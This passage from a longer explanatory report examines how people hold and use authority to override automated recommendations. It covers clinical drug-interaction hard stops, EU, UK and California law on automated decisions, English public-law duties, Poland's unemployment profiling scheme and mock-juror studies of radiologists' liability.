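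The strongest evidence on withholding the right to override comes from another trial led by Brian Strom, which ran at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007 and was published in 2010. It concerned warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together raise the risk of bleeding. Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, so a rule against prescribing the two together was a good candidate for strict enforcement.

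The researchers randomly divided 1,981 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, into two groups. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes how, when a clinician in the intervention group tried to order one of the two drugs for a patient already taking the other, a window appeared with a message that the order could not go through. The clinician could get around this by entering one particular reason for the antibiotic, the prevention of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, or by bypassing the computer and phoning the pharmacist. For the control group, the hospitals kept their usual practice of having a pharmacist phone the prescriber.

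The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the intervention group (57 percent) and 20 of 148 in the control group (14 percent). The painkiller trial, where prescribers only had to type a reason, found no such gap. The two trials involved different drugs and control groups, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that people will make a small effort to disagree but often won't make a large one.

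Four patients in the intervention group then had to wait up to three days for a drug they needed, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, and the trial ended early, after six months. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed. The hospitals' ethics board had worried instead that the control group would miss out on an obviously effective alert, and had approved the study only on the condition that the researchers monitored patients for harm.

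Under the ten-minute measure, dropping a necessary order counted as a success just as dropping a dangerous one did, which helps explain how the alert could look so successful and still cause trouble. If the intervention group had complied at the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. The alert therefore led them to drop roughly 85 more, with one known delay for about every 21 of these. The ordering figures do not include how many bleeds the alert prevented, so they are not enough to judge whether its benefits outweighed its harms. They do show that a designer who allows only one reason for overriding has to anticipate every case in which an override would be justified.

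### Hard stops since then

Hospitals continued to use hard stops, though the term's meaning varies. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* (2021) applies it to any alert that prescribers must answer before they can continue, while Penn Medicine reserves it for an alert that blocks the order. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review of 69 studies of alerts and prompts, found that almost all reported better prescribing, but singled out the Philadelphia delays as an exception. It also reported that surgical infections rose after one hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery.

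Many later blocks apply to laboratory tests, where a wait is usually less dangerous than a missing drug. *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing* (Doughman, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports that an ordinary alert in 2020 had no effect at the University of North Carolina's hospital. In 2022 the hospital blocked orders outside the guidelines and let a specialist physician approve exceptions. Cleveland Clinic also blocked duplicate tests after doctors ignored a pop-up. According to Today's Hospitalist's *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests*, its physicians accepted the block but insisted on a way round it, and can phone the laboratory to explain why they need the test. Cleveland Clinic's *Laboratory Stewardship* describes a notice that staff at its regional hospitals can bypass, partly because not everyone there enters orders by computer.

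An exception route also protects against bad data. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (2024), a trial of alerts about newer blood thinners, found that 16 of 243 alerts were false because the patient's record was incomplete. A strict block would have stopped those prescriptions too.

The people who impose a block may also have interests of their own. Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* that US hospitals must report every new positive *C. difficile* test and face financial penalties for high rates of positives after a patient's third day. At the hospital in *Three stages of laboratory stewardship in improving appropriate Clostridioides difficile testing* (2025), executives asked for lower rates after learning of possible penalties. Staff first made clinicians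 confirm a patient's symptoms before ordering a test. Later, specialists reviewed every order placed after the third day, when a positive result would count against the hospital. The policy had a medical justification, because needless tests lead to needless antibiotics. But it made testing harder without making it any harder to skip a needed test, and the hospital also had a financial reason to test less.

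A prompt can also change decisions without making it harder to disagree. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Extended-Spectrum Antibiotic Prescription Reduced With Help of Stewardship Prompt* reports on four randomised trials in which a prompt showed clinicians when a patient's risk of a drug-resistant infection was below 10 percent. Clinicians then prescribed broad-spectrum antibiotics less often.

### A table of rights for the readmission score

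In the invented hospital, the nurse could correct obvious mistakes without searching for a physician, and the physician could help patients the software missed. Every wait would have a deadline and a stated default. The people who set the cut-off would not audit its effects. Another hospital might reasonably choose differently, especially if it has fewer follow-up places or no physician on the ward at night.

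| Right | Who holds it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Nurse or physician | Either may book the recommended follow-up |
| Reject | Physician; nurse if the record shows a planned return | One-line reason; the patient gets ordinary care |
| Modify within limits | Nurse | May swap a home visit for a phone call, or the reverse, while places last |
| Modify freely | Physician | May choose any follow-up for any patient, marked or not; the manager keeps ten places free for unmarked patients |
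| Delay | Nurse or physician | Until the patient leaves; a marked patient then gets a phone call by default |
| Escalate | Nurse | The physician on duty answers within an hour, or the nurse's proposal stands |
| Suspend the system | Senior physician for one ward and one day; clinical committee for longer | Staff choose follow-up without the score, and the manager informs the vendor |
| Change the cut-off | Clinical committee, on the manager's proposal | The committee first sees how many patients would gain or lose a mark |
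| Change the model | Vendor proposes; clinical committee approves | The old version stays in use until the committee decides |
| Audit | Quality officer with no part in setting the cut-off | Checks a monthly sample of accepted and overridden recommendations, including unmarked patients |

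## What does the law require of the person who decides?

The law sets conditions on who decides and how, so a hospital is not entirely free to choose how it divides these rights. Lawmakers have used two main strategies. One restricts decisions that software makes without a person, which gives organisations a reason to involve someone. The other requires organisations to give that person information, training and authority. Public bodies must also follow older rules about how officials use their discretion, whether the advice comes from software or from a colleague.

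### Decisions made without a person

In 1978 France barred its courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved judging someone's behaviour. An EU directive extended the idea in 1995, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Its current form is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

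An organisation may let software decide alone only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data or other sensitive data also require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

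Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines adopted in 2017, Europe's data protection authorities required human involvement to be meaningful, because otherwise an organisation could avoid Article 22 by hiring someone to sign its decisions. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Approving every score does not count as meaningful involvement. The authorities also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so organisations must obey it even if nobody complains.

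In August 2026 the Dutch authority applied that prohibition to Uber, which has appealed. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how the company's software suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Because the authority found that the decisions were fully automated, the case does not show how much human review would have been enough.

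The EU may amend Article 22 but has not yet done so. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would let organisations use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision, and Rijo notes that the Commission also tried to move away from reading the article as a prohibition. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

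### When the score is the decision

Makers of advisory software can argue that Article 22 does not apply to them, because their customers make the decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made this argument before the EU's Court of Justice. It calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and supplied these scores to banks. After a bank refused her a loan, an applicant asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret.

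The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every instance. The Court of Justice was also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank could not explain it without knowing how it was calculated.

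In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan, but the score largely determined the outcome. The ruling therefore attached legal duties to real authority, which makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by adding a person who always agrees with the score.

The Court did not specify how strongly a bank must rely on a score, and a high rate of agreement does not always show strong reliance. At the invented hospital, 70 of the 100 marks turn out to be wrong, so a physician who accepted all 100 would plainly be relying on the software. If 95 of the marks were correct, the same record would be much weaker evidence that she relied on it. A court would also need to know how she reached her decisions.

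A later ruling (case C-203/22, February 2025) weakened secrecy as a defence. Organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. If they believe a trade secret is at stake, they must submit it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests involved, as Rijo describes. A European hospital with a vendor as secretive as Duke's might therefore have to explain a score even if it could not freely disclose how the score works.

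### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

UK law is now more permissive. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, whose safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026. An organisation may generally let software make a significant decision alone if it informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A solely automated decision that uses health data or other special category data is allowed only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

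Under Article 22A in *Rights of the data subject*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The article does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. A minister can also decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether the involvement in a given type of case is meaningful. A government could therefore tighten the test, or accept a fairly brief sign-off, without passing a new Act.

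The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has proposed more detailed criteria. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
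- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks; and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Checking an occasional sample is not enough, because software alone will have made the unchecked decisions. The review must also come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record the review. Designing the system does not count as involvement in each later decision.

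These criteria require decision authority and parts of override capability. A nurse who understands the score but is not allowed to reject it would fail the test, as would a physician who is allowed to reject it but does not know what it measures. The criteria do not mention time, although a physician with 20 seconds per patient could hardly meet them.

In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. This review is fairly easy because the manager can understand a list of late arrivals at a glance. A risk score built from hundreds of entries in a medical record would be much harder to check.

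The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions is not yet final. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still refers to the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI. Courts will have to take the finished code into account where relevant, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

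Employers already find it hard to tell decision support from solely automated decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Many had described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common this mistake is. But employers have an incentive to class a tool as decision support, because doing so removes the duties that apply to automated decisions.

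This incentive comes from the structure of the law. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the UK's safeguards do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. A job applicant can contest a rejection under Article 22C if nobody read her application, but not if a recruiter read it properly and gave the score too much weight.

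### Equipping the reviewer under the EU AI Act

Many duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system can be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. Systems that rank job applicants for a recruiter are one example. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines one such system, which scores applicants and produces a shortlist, while human resources staff make the final choice.

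The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision;
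- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

This is closer to a list of override capabilities than a grant of rights. A provider that supplies a working "reject" button cannot stop a hospital from disciplining a nurse who presses it. The duty concerning automation bias is also modest. It requires only that reviewers be able to remain aware of the tendency, which an hour's training might achieve without making them any less likely to follow bad advice.

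Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. If the invented hospital named the nurse as its overseer but let only physicians reject a recommendation, it would have trouble showing that she had the necessary authority.

However, the Act does not define "authority" or specify which of the eight rights in the previous section it includes. An organisation could argue that the right to escalate is enough. McClune (2026) objects in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody has explained how to meet or enforce the requirement, or exactly who the person should be. The Act does leave the choice of person to the organisation. This flexibility lets a hospital ward and a bank make the different arrangements they need, but it also makes a weak arrangement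 harder to challenge.

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two people must verify the match separately, and both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. EU or national law can lift this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. In these fields a false match can lead to detention, so the exception could remove the second check where a mistake would be especially serious.

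Punzi and colleagues consider recruitment software built on another company's language model. If that company discloses too little, the software's provider may be unable to gather the evidence it needs to show that it complies with the Act, and the employer may struggle to oversee the system. The recruiter may then have full authority to reject a ranking but not know enough to judge it. The Act also requires automatic logs, which could help an organisation reconstruct what happened. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that people can perform the oversight such rules require.

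These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment, covered in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. This amendment is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR.

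### California's definition and its rule for insurers

California's privacy rules define what counts as human involvement. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and healthcare. Technology does not count as replacing human decision-making if the person who decides meets three conditions. The person must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The duties for covered technology include giving notice and, in many cases, letting people opt out. They apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo.

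An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer treats as a primary factor. That wording would have brought California close to the SCHUFA ruling, but the regulator dropped it before finalising the rules in 2025. A reviewer who meets the three conditions may therefore give the score more weight than anything else, and the business will still owe the person affected none of the duties attached to automated decisions.

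California has a stronger rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, the state's SB 1120 has barred health plans and insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is medically necessary. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

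Insurers may still let software approve care. For the decisions it reserves for a clinician, the law names what the clinician must consider but sets no minimum time for doing so. An insurer could therefore assign one physician so many cases that she had little chance to disagree with the software.

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that included a right to appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect. Appeals let an organisation save its reviewers' time for contested cases, but they help only people who realise that something has gone wrong and have the energy to object.

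### What a public official must ask

Public authorities in England face two further rules, which judges developed without software in mind. The first forbids officials to fetter their discretion, which means treating a policy as binding when Parliament has given them a choice. In the leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the ministry had refused investment grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the ministry to have such a policy, provided that it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

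A benefits office may adopt a risk threshold, but its staff must remain willing to make exceptions. An instruction to reject every claim above a certain score would probably be unlawful if the statute gave officials a choice. An office that allows exceptions but never makes any is harder to challenge, because the claimant has to show that staff refused to consider exceptions, not just that they found every claim unpersuasive.

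The other rule concerns what officials need to find out before they decide. It comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (1976). A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, which meant choosing pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the previous council's scheme for comprehensive schools.

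As Huq explains, Lord Diplock tested the order by considering whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

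Huq argues that the same duty applies when an official relies on AI. The reliability of a system's output depends on its training data, design and testing. If the output materially influences a decision, the official needs to know something about the system's suitability and reliability, as well as the facts of the case. How much depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system.

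A reliable model can still be unsuitable for a particular use. The Taiwanese readmission model, for example, could be reliable but a poor way to choose patients for a preventive phone call, because it also counts planned readmissions. Even a careful review of one patient's record might not reveal this.

The main weakness of Huq's argument is that the duty is not very demanding. Courts largely let the authority choose what to investigate. In the 2014 *Plantagenet Alliance* case, about the reburial of Richard III, the court held that an authority does not breach the duty merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. It does so only if the missing information was so important that deciding without it was irrational. In his textbook *Administrative Law*, Paul Craig doubts that this standard is enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where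 fundamental rights are at risk.

Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more important the system's reliability becomes to a rational decision. This approach works well against an authority that never asked how accurate its software was, but less well against one that asked the vendor and relied on a promotional brochure without checking further. A judge might find the second authority careless but be unable to call it irrational. Craig's stricter review would probably catch more of these cases, but it would also draw judges further into technical disputes.

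In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal faulted a police force for never checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, and the court did not accept this as an excuse. The ruling rested on a statutory equality duty, a stronger duty than the one in *Tameside*, so it does not prove that *Tameside* requires as much. But it shows that judges can require a public body to investigate the software itself, even though an officer reviewed each match before acting.

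Lawyers have begun to give similar advice on *Tameside*. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns councils in *AI in local decision making* that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain where its key inputs came from or how good they were. The duty may also vary with what is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case that suggests a heavier duty of inquiry for some decisions to detain migrants, though the case was not about AI. Lord Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, predicted in an August lecture that judicial review would fill gaps between regulatory regimes in countries without a comprehensive AI law.

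### The readmission score under each rule

The invented hospital's duties would depend on where it was, who owned it and how its staff used the score. The table is based on the assumption that not receiving follow-up care can significantly affect a patient, which is plausible for a home visit but less so for a short phone call.

| Rule | When it would apply | What it would demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | In the EU, if staff merely follow the score | A physician who considers the case and can change the result; otherwise, an exception that permits the use of health data |
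| UK Articles 22A to 22D | In the UK, if nobody is meaningfully involved | Much the same; the ICO's draft guidance expects a review of each patient before the decision takes effect |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | In the EU, if the score is a high-risk system | Controls and information from the vendor; trained staff with authority and support from the hospital |
| California's privacy rules | Rarely, because they exempt most patient records and non-profit hospitals | Staff who can interpret the score, analyse it with other information and change the result |
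| California's SB 1120 | When an insurer reviews whether a home visit is medically necessary | A qualified clinician's decision before the insurer refuses, delays or changes the visit |
| English public law | If a public hospital uses a legal discretion | Willingness to make exceptions; reasonable inquiry into what the score predicts and how well |

The AI Act might not cover the score. If the software were a medical device that needs outside certification, the Act would cover it and the duties would start in August 2028. If a public hospital used the score to assess who was eligible for a healthcare service, the duties would start in December 2027.

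The 900 unmarked patients raise the hardest problem. Under the ICO's draft guidance, software makes a decision when it evaluates personal information and the result influences what happens to someone. Leaving a patient unmarked could meet that description if unmarked patients never receive follow-up. At ten minutes per patient, the physician would need about 17 hours to review only the 100 marked patients and about 167 hours to review all 1,000.

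The hospital could reduce that burden by adding the review to the discharge conversation, when a physician or nurse sees the patient anyway. The conversation would count as a review only if the person leading it could change the outcome, which would be impossible if the hospital reserved every follow-up place for marked patients. The table of rights keeps ten places free for unmarked patients, which would give the physician some discretion, but she would still have to consider each of the 900 before they went home.

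## What stops people from using the authority they have?

A physician at the invented hospital could hold every right in the table above and still accept all 100 high-risk marks. She may agree with them, but she may also lack the time to check them, be unsure which reasons for rejecting a mark are acceptable, or expect trouble if she rejects one and the patient comes back.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, considers it a mistake to assume that the people who supervise a system have the authority to overrule it or suitable means of doing so (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to depart from it, and intentions that fit the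 job.

### Time, information, controls, rules and managers

Lack of time lowers the override rate even when the reviewer is willing to disagree. Suppose a physician needs ten minutes to check each recommendation and has five hours to handle 100 of them. She checks 30 and accepts the other 70 without checking. If she rejects a fifth of those she checks, she overrides 6 recommendations. With enough time to check them all, she would have overridden about 20.

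More time helps only if the operator has something to check the score against. The EDPS observes that when a system works on complex or specialised data, operators may feel unqualified to challenge it. They could ask a colleague, but in *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) suspects that they will do so less often because a numerical score gives an impression of certainty. The argument is theoretical, but it describes a problem that an organisation could easily miss. For example, a physician who no longer asks the nurse may not learn that a patient lives alone.

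Poor controls can stop a reviewer from correcting a mistake they have already spotted. The EDPS describes interfaces that respond slowly or give manual input a lower priority than automation. The Philadelphia drug alert had a similar effect, because in most cases a clinician could get past it only by phoning a pharmacist.

Many organisations also fail to explain when a person should intervene. Since 2010, courts in Spain's Basque Country have used a scale originally designed for the police to assess the risk of severe intimate partner violence. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the scores and were unsure how much weight to give them. Reviewers without this guidance can follow the score and avoid having to justify their own rule for when to ignore it.

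Managers can discourage overrides without forbidding them. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian scheme called Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent them debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that many processed them without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS also cites experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An organisation that wants reviewers to catch unfair recommendations therefore has to reward fairness too.

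In one of the EDPS's examples, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no decision authority and could not change how the algorithm was applied. More time and training might have helped the Robodebt staff, who had authority and did not use it, but would have made little difference to Ofqual's advisers.

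### Presuming that the decision is automated

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) proposes a presumption of automation where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation would treat the system as if it were making the decisions alone, and set up effective oversight accordingly. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS compares such arrangements to what one researcher calls "quasi-automation".

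The proposal is about good practice, and the EDPS states that its paper does not interpret the law. Like the SCHUFA ruling, the proposal assesses a decision by what determines the result rather than by who signs it. Neither the EDPS nor the court specifies how much reliance counts as heavy.

Still, presuming that reviewers defer to the score has a practical advantage. An organisation can rarely tell whether a particular reviewer deferred to the score or agreed with it, and the presumption lets it improve the review without finding out. If the presumption is wrong, the result is some unnecessary oversight. The greater danger is that the organisation responds by adding a second reviewer with the same targets and the same three minutes per case.

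### Poland's unemployment profiles

A Polish government scheme that ran from 2014 to 2019 had nearly all of these obstacles at once. The country's job centres, in almost 350 towns and cities, lacked the money to help everyone who was unemployed. A new profiling tool was supposed to match help to need and make decisions more uniform.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how the software scored the answers to 24 questions and then assigned the person to one of three profiles. Eight answers, such as age, sex and education, came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. The shares below come from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

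| Profile | Supposed employment potential | Share of unemployed people | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | 2 to 5 percent | A limited range, including money to start a business |
| II | Average | About two thirds | The widest range, with priority |
| III | Lowest | About 30 percent | No regular programmes; special programmes that job centres rarely ran |

Counsellors could change a profile, but official figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska show that they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. Other counts put the rate higher, but still below 4 percent. Counsellors knew they had this right, since 49.3 percent had used it at least once. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If each counsellor had profiled that many people and changed 0.58 percent of the results, each would have made between one and two changes.

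The procedure made it much easier to accept a profile than to change one. The counsellor could accept a profile without explanation, but to change it she had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it registered every change. She also had very little time, since the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question she had to fill in. The following year, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less.

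In its training material, the ministry told counsellors that they could change a profile if an unemployed person's attitude did not seem to match his answers, but it gave them little guidance on what to do if they doubted the scoring. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

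Counsellors could also influence the result through the answers they entered, which the override rate does not capture. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that the software listed 22 obstacles to finding work, but not homelessness. For a homeless person, one counsellor entered "too much competition" if she thought the only problem was the missing address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if she thought it was hygiene. Counsellors may never have asked some questions aloud, because they believed they already knew the answers.

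In a later study, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), the same researchers concluded that such workarounds, along with policy and working conditions, helped explain why staff who were critical of the algorithm rarely overrode it. Choosing a different answer required no justification and left no record of a disagreement. Counsellors therefore had more authority in practice than the 0.58 percent suggests, but they used some of it where the ministry could not see it. The unemployed person also did not see which answers the counsellor ticked, and could not appeal against the profile.

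The scheme ended after a court ruling that did not depend on whether counsellors had reviewed the profiles properly. The digital rights group Panoptykon went to court to obtain the questions and scoring rules. The national audit office found the tool ineffective and potentially discriminatory, partly because it scored women differently from men. Poland's human rights commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019, according to AlgorithmWatch.

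### When few overrides are a good sign

A low override rate can also mean that the recommendations are good. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS accepts that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but also sees it as a reason to ask whether officers are exercising their own judgement, which the agreement rate alone cannot show.

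A high rate of intervention can also be a sign of a problem. The EDPS warns in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that a system which needs frequent intervention to work properly should not be used until it is fixed.

This defence is weak in the Polish case, because 0.58 percent would be the right rate only if the software chose the correct profile more than 99 percent of the time. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the software relied on unreliable data and a misapplied psychometric model, and that its designers had fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance. The ministry wanted about 60 percent of people in the middle profile and adjusted the formula to produce roughly that share. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily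 work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed.

### Who takes the blame

Counsellors in Poland worried about what would happen to them if they changed a profile and someone objected. Reviewers elsewhere have similar reason to worry, because they are the most visible people in the process. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to the EDPS's summary of Elish's argument, when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

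At the invented hospital, a frail patient whom the software did not mark might collapse at home. The family would see the physician's signature on the discharge form, but probably not the manager's choice of cut-off or the vendor's choice of what to predict. Green (2022) argues that policies requiring human oversight make this worse, because they let vendors and public agencies shirk accountability for the harm algorithms cause.

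The moral crumple zone does not by itself explain why reviewers accept recommendations, because a physician who took the same blame for every bad outcome would have no reason to prefer accepting a score to rejecting it. Blame gives her a reason to accept only if she expects to be blamed more for a bad outcome after rejecting the score than after accepting it.

Experiments with mock jurors have found such a difference. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used an AI system and whether it had found the abnormality. AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, gives the results:

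| What the AI system did | Held the radiologist liable: brain bleed | Held the radiologist liable: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the abnormality too | 50.0 percent | 63.5 percent |
| Flagged the abnormality | 72.9 percent | 78.7 percent |

More people held the radiologist liable for the same mistake when the AI system had been right. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing an abnormality the AI system had found could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI.

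When participants learned that half of the abnormalities the system flagged were false alarms, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent. This is reasonable, since it is easier to excuse someone for dismissing an alarm that is wrong half the time.

In a 2026 follow-up study, liability fell to 53 percent when the radiologist had reviewed the scan twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. A second review takes time, which is part of what hospitals hope to save by buying the software. AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether a second review would help a radiologist when the AI system misses the abnormality, and that the study cannot predict real-world outcomes.

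Reading a short case differs greatly from sitting through a trial, and not every country uses juries. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) points out that court-appointed experts determine liability in some legal systems, so the earlier US findings might not apply there. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, notes that a clinician may be liable for following an incorrect recommendation as well as for rejecting a correct one. It also reports that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI is a possible factor.

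Fear of blame may influence reviewers whatever the courts decide. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* reports that physicians interviewed about AI in psychiatry were wary of the legal risk when their assessment differed from the system's recommendation. One expected that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and a patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the mock-jury studies, warns in Radiology Business that radiologists have a reason to go along with AI, because if they reject its finding and turn out to be wrong, their disagreement will count against them.

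### Why a careful reviewer accepts

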